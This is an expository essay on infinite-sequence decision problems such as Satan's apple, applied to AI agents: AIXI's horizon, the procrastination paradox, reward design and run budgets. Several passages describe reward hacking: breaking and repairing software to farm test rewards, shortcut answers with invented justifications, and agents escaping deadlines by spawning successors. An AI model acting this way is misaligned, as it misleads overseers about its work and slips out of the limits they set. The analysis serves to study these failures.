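Suppose Eve initially gives herself a 1% chance of being someone who never stops, and otherwise a 50% chance of stopping at each offer. If she takes piece 1, her probability of never stopping rises to about 2%, which is low enough to make the piece worth taking. If she also takes piece 2, it rises to about 4%. The expected value of continuing would then be about 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 she can get by refusing piece 2, so she should stop.

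But if Eve can work this out in advance, she knows that she will stop, so she should have given probability 0 to never stopping from the beginning. At that probability, she has no reason to refuse piece 2 or any later piece.

Some decision theorists treat this back and forth as part of deliberation. In *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, Pacuit describes an agent who calculates expected utilities, uses the results to revise its probabilities, and then calculates again. If we ignore the time and effort of calculating, the agent can settle on an act only when it reaches an equilibrium, where further deliberation would change nothing.

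To apply this to Eve, let *q*ₙ be the probability that she would take piece *n* if she had taken all the earlier ones. Having taken piece *n*, she will take all the rest with probability

*q*ₙ₊₁ × *q*ₙ₊₂ × *q*ₙ₊₃ × ….

Eve raises *q*ₙ if taking piece *n* has a higher expected utility than refusing it, and lowers *q*ₙ if refusing has the higher expected utility. To do this, she first adds a constant to make all her utilities positive. She then multiplies *q*ₙ by the expected utility of taking the piece and divides by her average expected utility at that offer. Under this rule, a probability of exactly 0 or 1 never changes.

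In every equilibrium, each *q*ₙ is either 0 or 1. To see why, consider the probabilities of refusal, 1 − *q*ₙ:

- **Their sum is infinite.** Eve is then certain to stop eventually, with probability 1, so taking the next piece is always better. Any *q*ₙ strictly between 0 and 1 will rise.
- **Their sum is finite.** The probability that she takes all the remaining pieces then approaches 1, so from some point on, refusing is better. Any *q*ₙ strictly between 0 and 1 after that point will fall. In equilibrium, all these late values must therefore be 1. Now take the last *q*ₙ that lies strictly between 0 and 1, if there is one. If some later value is 0, she will stop there, so taking piece *n* is better and *q*ₙ will rise. If all later values are 1, she will never stop, so refusing is better and *q*ₙ will fall.

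Deliberation can therefore end with Eve certain of when she will stop. But it can also end with every *q*ₙ equal to 1, and then she takes the whole apple. This is an equilibrium only because the rule can't change a probability of 1. If she were certain to take all the later pieces, she would do better to refuse the present one.

None of the equilibria is stable either. If infinitely many of the values are 0 and we raise one of them slightly, Eve would still stop at a later 0, so taking the piece is better and the value keeps rising. If only finitely many are 0, the values are all 1 from some point on. If we lower one of those slightly, refusing that piece is better and the value keeps falling. So an equilibrium in which Eve stops after a million pieces depends on her being absolutely certain that she would refuse the next one.

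Under Satan's original rules, deliberating like this doesn't help if Eve's present choice has no influence on later ones. Taking piece *n* is better by 1/2ⁿ whatever probabilities she assigns to her later choices, so every *q*ₙ between 0 and 1 keeps rising.

### The million-and-first piece

Suppose Eve has taken exactly the first million pieces under the original rules, and Satan offers her another. The approaches give her different advice:

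| Approach | Advice |
|---|---|
| expected utility, if this choice has no influence on later ones | take it |
| having bound herself to a million pieces | she has no choice left |
| deliberation with feedback, without influence | take it |
| cohesive decision theory | either is permissible |
| a rule against taking infinitely many pieces | none |
| evidential reasoning about later choices | refuse if taking it is evidence that she won't stop |
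| keeping to a plan to take a million pieces | refuse it |
| judging only her present decision | take it |
| judging all the outcomes she can still reach | possibly, neither is permissible |

A rule against taking infinitely many pieces applies to the whole sequence of choices. It correctly rules out taking every piece, but Eve can't use it to decide which piece to refuse, because she has taken only finitely many at every offer. Arntzenius and colleagues reject such rules because people face decisions one at a time, and a rule that applies only to the whole sequence wouldn't motivate any single decision. They acknowledge that others, such as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, allow a sequence to be irrational even when none of its choices is. On that view, we could criticise Fred for saying "0" every time, but he still wouldn't know when to say "1".

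Evidential reasoning does apply to single choices. Advisor 37 might think that the other advisors reason similarly, and take a refusal as evidence that they will refuse too. Eve might think the same about her later selves. At piece 1,000,001, very weak evidence would be enough to justify refusing, because this piece and all the later ones together are worth only 1/2^1,000,000. She should refuse if taking the piece raises her probability of losing the Garden by more than a tenth of that amount.

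This can even give her a reason to stop at a particular piece. Suppose taking any piece raises that probability by one in a million and changes nothing else. The expected penalty for each piece is 0.00001, so she should take the first sixteen and refuse the rest. But if she becomes certain that she will refuse all the later pieces, taking the seventeenth no longer indicates that she will lose the Garden, so she has no reason to refuse it. Meacham assumes that Eve's choices are evidentially independent, in which case evidential decision theory tells her to take every piece. Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, reject the evidential argument for refusing, because refusing one piece doesn't cause anyone to refuse the others.

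Keeping to a good-enough plan is more dependable, if Eve can do it. As Gallow formulates the view, a supporter of such a norm would have her form the most choiceworthy plan at the start and, other things being equal, stick to it. Since Eve has no best plan, she would have to settle for a good one. Suppose she plans to take a million pieces. A plan to take a million and one would be better, and if she may revise her plan whenever she finds a better one, she will do so forever. The norm therefore has to forbid some revisions that look like improvements, even though she has learned nothing new. By following it, Eve gives up less than a millionth of the apple and avoids a penalty of 10. But the norm assumes that her plan can affect what she does, which is false in the case without influence.

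Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make now, so Eve shouldn't judge the sequence at all. It would be wonderful if someone had discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, but nobody can now make that happen. Similarly, Eve at piece 1,000,001 can't make her later decisions, so a complete series of refusals isn't one of her options. She can decide to take this piece or to refuse it, and if her later choices don't depend on this one, she should decide to take it.

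This view supports the second thesis, but if we can't judge sequences of actions for rationality, we also can't use a series of bad trades to show that someone's preferences are irrational. Hedden accepts this and uses it to reject money-pump arguments, including those against cyclic preferences. We would then need a different kind of criticism of the professor who pays the dean $60 and ends up with the original job.

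Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, takes nearly the opposite view, that an agent should look at the outcomes of all the plans still available and choose an action that belongs to an acceptable plan. Suppose Eve disappears from the Garden at one o'clock only if she accepts every offer. Then the outcomes of taking more and more pieces don't approach the outcome of taking them all, because she remains in the Garden in each of them. Every outcome she can reach is worse than another she can reach, and Kowalczyk thinks it plausible that she faces a rational dilemma, in which no choice is permissible.

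Kowalczyk also describes a version in which the outcomes do approach a limit. Eve agrees to leave the Garden by half past one in exchange for the first piece of apple, and by a quarter past one for the second. Each further piece halves the time she has left after one o'clock, so if she takes every piece, she has to leave at one. She accepts every offer because she cares only about having more apple, as long as she has some time in the Garden to eat it. Kowalczyk attributes the result to Eve's preferences. Eve would give up almost all her remaining time in the Garden for a sliver of apple, but would also give up almost all the apple for a moment in the Garden.

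## Do these results matter for AI agents on long tasks?

The designer of an AI agent can choose how much the agent cares about distant steps, what it may assume about its later choices, and which steps earn a reward, whereas Eve has to accept her preferences and Satan's rules as they are. These design choices can either rule out the failures described so far or build them in.

### AIXI's horizon

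Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to act well in an unknown environment. At each step, it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It gives a weight to each environment in a very large class, which includes all computable ones, and updates these weights as it learns. It then searches through the possible futures for the action with the highest expected total reward.

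Defining that total requires choosing a horizon. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares a fixed lifetime, in which all rewards up to step *m* count equally and later ones don't count, with an endless horizon, in which the weights on rewards add up to a finite number. With either horizon, every environment has a best plan, because rewards are bounded, each step has finitely many possible actions and observations, and rewards in the distant future add little or nothing to the total.

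No program can compute AIXI's choices with either horizon. If one could, we could write an environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. AIXI would give this environment some weight *w* above zero. In it, AIXI would keep receiving 0 and would come to expect almost no reward from its own plan. But it would calculate that deviating is worth at least *w*, so it would not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

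A program might still approximate AIXI by revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter think an ideal agent must be at least this approximable to guide practical research. Under Hutter's original definition of value, a near-optimal AIXI with a fixed lifetime meets this standard, but one with an endless horizon may not.

The endless horizon is only part of the cause. Some environments that AIXI considers may stop producing observations, which we can treat as the environment ending. The original definition includes only the rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The agent chooses the second action because it assigns the first a value of 0.

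Calculating such values is hard because looking further ahead can reveal that a history ends, which cancels rewards already counted. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward when the agent receives it. Since no reward is negative, looking further ahead can then only raise the expected total, so a program can approach the true value from below. Under this definition, a near-optimal AIXI meets the standard with an endless horizon too.

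Exact optimality is harder because of ties. Calculating two values to more decimal places can show that they differ, but never that they are equal. In his 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike extends the analysis to agents that explore more than AIXI does, and again finds that some of them can be approximated if they settle for near-optimal plans.

Everitt and colleagues have a different reason to fix a finite lifetime. Their agents treat their own actions as evidence about the environment, with one version using only its next action and another using its whole future plan. The two agree when only one decision remains, but can disagree before that. The second version has to calculate what it would observe given that it follows a certain plan. If it gives each planned action a probability of at most 0.9, it follows the plan for *m* steps with probability at most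 0.9^*m*. The probability of following the plan can be positive for every finite *m*, but it is zero for an endless plan, so the usual formula for conditional probability no longer applies.

A fixed lifetime avoids this problem and keeps the total reward finite. But the agent ignores whatever happens afterwards, so it would accept any harm at step *m* + 1 for a slightly higher reward at step *m*.

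### The procrastination paradox

AIXI assumes that it will keep maximising reward. An agent that can rewrite its own code must predict what its later versions will do, and it may rely on them too much.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. Pressing at any step is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0. Unlike the waiting problem, this one has best plans, and one of them is to press now.

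Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe how the agent could nevertheless wait forever. Their agent has a default action, which here is to press. An untrusted part of its program may suggest another action, but must supply a formal proof that the suggestion is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. This looks like a safe design, since the agent departs from the default only when it has a proof that doing so costs nothing. But the agent can reason as follows:

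1. If I wait, my next version will either press or do something that it has proved to be at least as good as pressing.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. So the button will get pressed either way, and waiting is at least as good as pressing now.

The agent therefore waits. Every later version finds the same proof and waits too. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after a 2013 report by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

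Ann made the same mistake when she valued every node at 1 and never left. The agent's values are consistent from step to step, but nothing ever makes them true. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* compares the argument to a proof by induction with no base case.

The faulty assumption is the second step, in which the agent trusts every proof by a successor that uses the same mathematical theory. Suppose a theory is strong enough to express basic arithmetic and proves "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" for some statement S. According to Löb's theorem, the theory then also proves S. A theory that proves this conditional for every statement, as trusting all its proofs requires, can therefore prove everything, including 0 = 1.

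Suppose we instead give the agent ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent. ZFC can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so the argument for waiting fails and the agent presses the button. But the agent also can't approve a successor that uses ZFC, even an obviously safe one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. An agent needs to trust its own proofs enough to improve itself, but not so much that it can justify waiting forever.

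The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept a faulty proof of anything, and might by luck accept the best possible plan.

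### What the repairs cost

The simplest repair gives each version of the agent a slightly weaker theory than the version before it. Theory 0 is ZFC, and each higher-numbered theory adds the assumption that whatever the theory just below it proves is true. An agent with theory 7 can approve a successor with theory 6, and so on down to 0. If the agent uses these approvals to wait, it can put off pressing the button only seven times, because the version with theory 0 can't justify another delay. But by this argument, it can also improve itself only seven times.

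*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why delegation is so demanding. An agent that hands over control has to vouch in advance for every judgement its successor might make, rather than trust the one judgement needed to permit a single action. The paper also discusses endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power.

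Fallenstein and Soares find a more promising repair in such a sequence, where each theory trusts the next only about claims that a finite observation could refute if they were false. In a computable environment, these claims include "The AI will never destroy the world", because if the AI does destroy the world, it does so by some particular step, but not "Someone will eventually press the button", because no finite period of waiting can refute it.

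Discounting puts claims about total reward into the right form. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and their weights γ₀, γ₁, γ₂, … have a finite sum. Let *x*ₜ be the rewards after a suggested action and *y*ₜ the rewards after the default. The suggestion is at least as good exactly when, for all *T* and *T*′,

γ₀*x*₀ + … + γ_*T* *x*_*T* + (all weights after *T*) ≥ γ₀*y*₀ + … + γ_*T*′ *y*_*T*′.

The left side is calculated as if the suggestion earns the highest possible reward at every step after *T*. If the suggestion is worse, even those rewards eventually can't make up the difference. For example, suppose the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and the default earns 1 at once while the suggestion earns nothing. After 22 steps without a reward, the remaining weights add up to about 0.985, so the suggestion can no longer catch up.

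With this repair, an agent can approve an unlimited series of successors, provided that its rewards and weights are computable. The drawback is that the agent must care when things happen. Pressing the button tomorrow is then worth only 0.9, so no sound theory can prove that waiting is as good as pressing now. In effect, the repair restores continuity at infinity. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post asks whether we want that in general, and whether a flourishing human civilisation that died out after some finite number of years could ever be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely.

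Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In the post, agents consult a reflective oracle, a device that gives consistent answers about the likely outputs of programs, including programs that consult it. Each agent must press if the probability that a later agent will press is below 1, and may do anything otherwise. Suppose the oracle gives a probability below 1 that agent 5 or a later agent will press. Then the probability for agent 6 onwards is also below 1, so agent 5 has to press, and the oracle was wrong. The only consistent answer is therefore that someone will certainly press. But given that answer, no agent has to press, so the answer remains consistent even if nobody ever does.

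*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes changing the rules of reasoning instead. It shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form statements about their own beliefs, and offers two logics that avoid this. But to stay consistent, an agent must give up at least one of five things: unlimited self-reference, general trust in its own beliefs, belief in all theorems, drawing every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, and believing that it believes whatever it believes.

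Another commenter doubts that endless buck-passing could really happen, and thinks it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite problems. The reply is that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a theory that misses this hasn't captured how people reason. That is a good reason to distrust the theory, but it isn't evidence that an agent with a deadline would keep passing the buck.

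### Turning a goal into rewards

Designers usually care about how a whole task turns out, but a learning agent usually receives rewards step by step. Computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that we can describe any goal as maximising the expected sum of such rewards. Several authors have worked out the conditions this requires.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts with preferences over pairs of a starting state and a plan. If the past matters to these preferences, it becomes part of the state. Pitis assumes the usual conditions for expected utility and adds three others:

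- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two plans are equally good from a state if they lead to the same process from there.
- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent ranks two continuations the same way just before and just after it takes an action.
- **Horizon continuity:** if the agent follows a plan for *n* steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of the original plan as *n* grows.

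It follows that the value *U* of taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a plan has the form

*U*(*s*, *a*, then the plan) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + Γ(*s*, *a*) E[*U*(*s*′, the plan)].

This resembles Bellman's equation, but the discount factor Γ can depend on the state and the action, and can exceed 1. For example, someone might value a good concert 10 units more than a bad one. If taking a music course first raises that difference to 12, the course has a Γ of 1.2.

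Earlier authors ruled out factors above 1 by imagining that the agent repeats an action with such a factor forever, which multiplies differences in value without limit. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible, and that a chess program has no reason to consider repeating the same pawn move forever. Horizon continuity still requires discounting in the long run.

The proof of the equation doesn't use horizon continuity, so preferences can have a step-by-step form and still lead to endless delay. In the button problem, for example, waiting has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, so "wait once, then press" is worth 1 and is a best plan. Pitis proves, assuming horizon continuity, that if a best plan exists, the agent can take that plan's first action in each state forever without loss. In the button problem, the agent would then wait forever, which is worth 0. The proof doesn't apply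 there because waiting *n* steps and then pressing is worth 1 for every *n*, which violates horizon continuity.

Pitis also shows how to replace a variable Γ with any fixed γ below 1 while keeping the optimal values the same. The new reward for an action is its optimal value minus γ times the expected optimal value of the next state. In the button problem with γ = 0.9, this method would give waiting a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 at every step. Waiting forever would then be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as pressing, because the agent would be rewarded for keeping its opportunity open. Horizon continuity rules this case out. Even when horizon continuity holds, the new rewards may rank inferior plans in the wrong order, which matters for any agent that doesn't find the best plan.

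Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use preferences over finite histories instead. They build on work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who required that putting the same step in front of two histories never reverse their order. Bowling and colleagues require more: the extra step *t* must multiply the difference in value between the histories by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. They prove that preferences meet this condition and the usual expected-utility conditions exactly when some reward *r* and discount γ give

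*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*)

for every step *t* and finite history *h*. With γ(*t*) = 1 throughout, this covers Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's condition for adding rewards without discounting.

To rank endless plans, Bowling and colleagues compare them over longer and longer periods. One plan is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its history so far is always at least as good. This is close to the overtaking criterion. We can now see how each set of conditions treats the problems from earlier sections:

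| Problem | Pitis | Bowling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| press a button at any time | horizon continuity fails | allowed |
| stop at step *n* for a chance of 1 − 1/*n* to win 1 | horizon continuity fails | allowed, but no plan is best |
| lose 1 the first time you go left | horizon continuity fails | allowed |
| Satan's apple | horizon continuity fails | the rule for endless plans fails |
| take 2, or enter the payment arrangement | allowed if the arrangement has a definite value | allowed, but the plans have no ranking |

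In the third problem, going right has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, while going left has a reward of −1 and a factor of 0, so later steps don't count. These values fit Bowling and colleagues' equation, yet "always left" passes the one-step check. A goal can therefore have a valid reward function even when one-step checks are unreliable.

Eve's goal doesn't fit Bowling and colleagues' rule at all, because no finite history contains the event she most wants to avoid. After any finite number of offers, she is best off if she has taken every piece, so the rule would rank taking every piece highest.

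Some goals violate independence even when the horizon is short. Suppose an agent must maximise its expected result while keeping its expected cost at or below 10. Option *A* has a result of 5 and a cost of 10, and option *B* has a result of 8 and a cost of 14, so the agent has to choose *A*. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or nothing at no cost. The expected costs fall to 5 and 7, both within the limit, and *B* is better because its expected result is 4 instead of 2.5. This reversal violates independence, and like the game-show contestant, the agent may plan to choose *B* before the toss and want *A* afterwards. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such constraints can also violate continuity in probabilities.

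A dislike of variation causes a different failure. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and can then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses whichever reward brings the total to 1. Its choice depends on the first reward, so no reward function based only on the latest step can produce this behavior. Designers can fix this by letting the second reward also depend on the first.

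### One score or a score for each step

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning can treat a complete response as one action with one score, which corresponds to the normal form. It can also treat each token as an action, with the text so far as the state, which corresponds to the extensive form. For an agent that uses software, an action might instead be a command or a message.

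If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, the sequential and one-shot descriptions give every plan the same value. The response also has a maximum length, so the result for finite horizons applies and both descriptions have the same best plans. They differ in how easily the model can find those plans.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training that makes a successful response more likely therefore tends to reinforce all of its steps, including mistakes the model later corrected. Likewise, training on a failed attempt tends to make its good steps less likely. These errors average out over enough attempts, because good steps lead to success more often than bad ones.

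But this can take very many attempts. Suppose a task has 50 steps, the model gets each right with probability 0.9, and it succeeds only if all are right. It succeeds about once in 194 attempts, and the average failed attempt contains about 45 correct steps. The single score of 0 for a failed attempt doesn't show which steps were wrong.

An agent may also receive new information partway through a task. Like the executive who sensibly invests and then pulls back, it may run a resource-intensive test, learn that its approach won't work, and give up. A low score for that attempt doesn't mean running the test was a mistake.

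Scoring each step gives faster feedback, but someone has to decide how much to reward each step. One method estimates the chance of success before and after the step and uses the difference as the reward. If the estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward is 0.2. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first, so an agent gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. If the designer instead gives a reward of 0.1 whenever the software passes a test, the agent can collect more reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing the software. In a run of 1,000 steps, 500 such cycles would earn 50, far more than a bonus of 1 for finishing the job.

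Something similar can happen when an agent changes its own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that even if the agent never changes its goals, its true score can fall because the proxy measure differs from the real objective.

A single score at the end can also leave too much undecided. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best plan changes when the reward changes slightly. If no reward changes by more than *e*, the optimal values change by at most *e*/(1 − γ). This limit grows as the horizon lengthens and γ approaches 1. An error of 0.001 can shift the optimal values by up to 0.1 when γ is 0.99, and by up to 1 when γ is 0.999.

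A small change in reward can change which plan is best while barely changing the best achievable value. Suppose two responses reach the correct answer, one by sound reasoning and one by a shortcut with an invented justification. If the reward depends only on the answer, the two are tied. A bonus of 0.001 for the shortcut, perhaps because it is shorter, makes it the only optimal response. Xu uses such ties to explain why models trained on final answers can produce spurious reasoning or ignore instructions about format. Designers can also use a small bonus to break ties in favor of responses that follow instructions.

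Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a reward for keeping choices random, prevents these sudden jumps. If the weight on randomness is 0.1, the bonus of 0.001 raises the probability of the shortcut only from 50% to about 50.25%. But the model also chooses worse responses more often. These theorems concern plans that are optimal for a given reward, and actual training may not reach those plans.

### When the run has to end

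A run of an AI agent ends when it uses up its time, money or computing budget. If the agent knows the limit and maximises expected utility, the finite results apply exactly, however long the run is. An agent that wants a button pressed within 1,000 steps can't justify never pressing it, because at the last step it can't leave the job to a later version of itself. It may still put off pressing until step 1,000, and if the run unexpectedly ends at step 990, it gets nothing.

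When the agent doesn't know the limit, the risk of being cut off acts as a discount. Suppose that in the waiting problem, the run ends after each step with probability 0.01, and an agent that hasn't stopped by then gets nothing. Stopping at step *n* is then worth 0.99^(*n* − 1) × (1 − 1/*n*). The value is highest, about 0.822, at steps 10 and 11. If the risk is only 0.0001 per step, the best steps are 100 and 101, with a value of about 0.980.

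The risk can vary from step to step. Suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the run is certain to end eventually, whatever the agent does. Events after step *t* can then change a plan's expected payoff by at most the probability that the run lasts beyond *t*. That probability tends to zero as *t* grows, so continuity at infinity holds for expected payoffs and the one-step check is reliable.

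It is essential that the run is certain to end. Suppose the risk of being cut off is 1/4 after the first step, 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third, and so on. The run then has a 50% chance of never ending. In the waiting problem, stopping at step *n* is worth (1 − 1/*n*²)/2, which keeps rising towards 1/2 without reaching it, so there is again no best plan.

Even when the finite results hold exactly, they may help little in practice. Suppose an agent scores 1 only if it goes right at all 1,000 steps of a task. The one-step check can detect that "always left" is a bad plan only at step 1,000, after 999 moves to the right, where going right once more would gain 1. A learner that goes right 99% of the time reaches that point about once in 23,000 attempts, and one that goes right half the time will practically never reach it.

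Longer tasks also require more precise tests of one-shot gains. If a run has a constant 0.0001 risk of ending after each step, a plan whose largest one-shot gain is η can fall short of the best by up to 10,000η, according to the earlier bound. Passing a test that detects only gains above 0.001 would therefore show only that the shortfall is at most 10, which is already certain because the payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

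Satan's exact trick can't work in a finite run, but a similar problem can arise when harm is rare. Suppose each action yields 0.001 and has a one in a million chance of causing a loss of 10,000. Its expected value is −0.009, so an agent that knew the risk would refuse. But someone who tested 10,000 actions would have only about a 1% chance of seeing the loss, and might conclude that every action was worthwhile. An agent that took a million such actions would have about a 63% chance of causing the loss at least once. In this case, judging each action separately works only if the judge can estimate very small risks.

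The results for endless horizons become relevant again when an agent can affect how long it runs. If it can request more time whenever its budget runs low, or start a successor with a new budget, the limit no longer forces it to finish. A deadline therefore prevents endless delay only if it applies to the agent and all its successors together.
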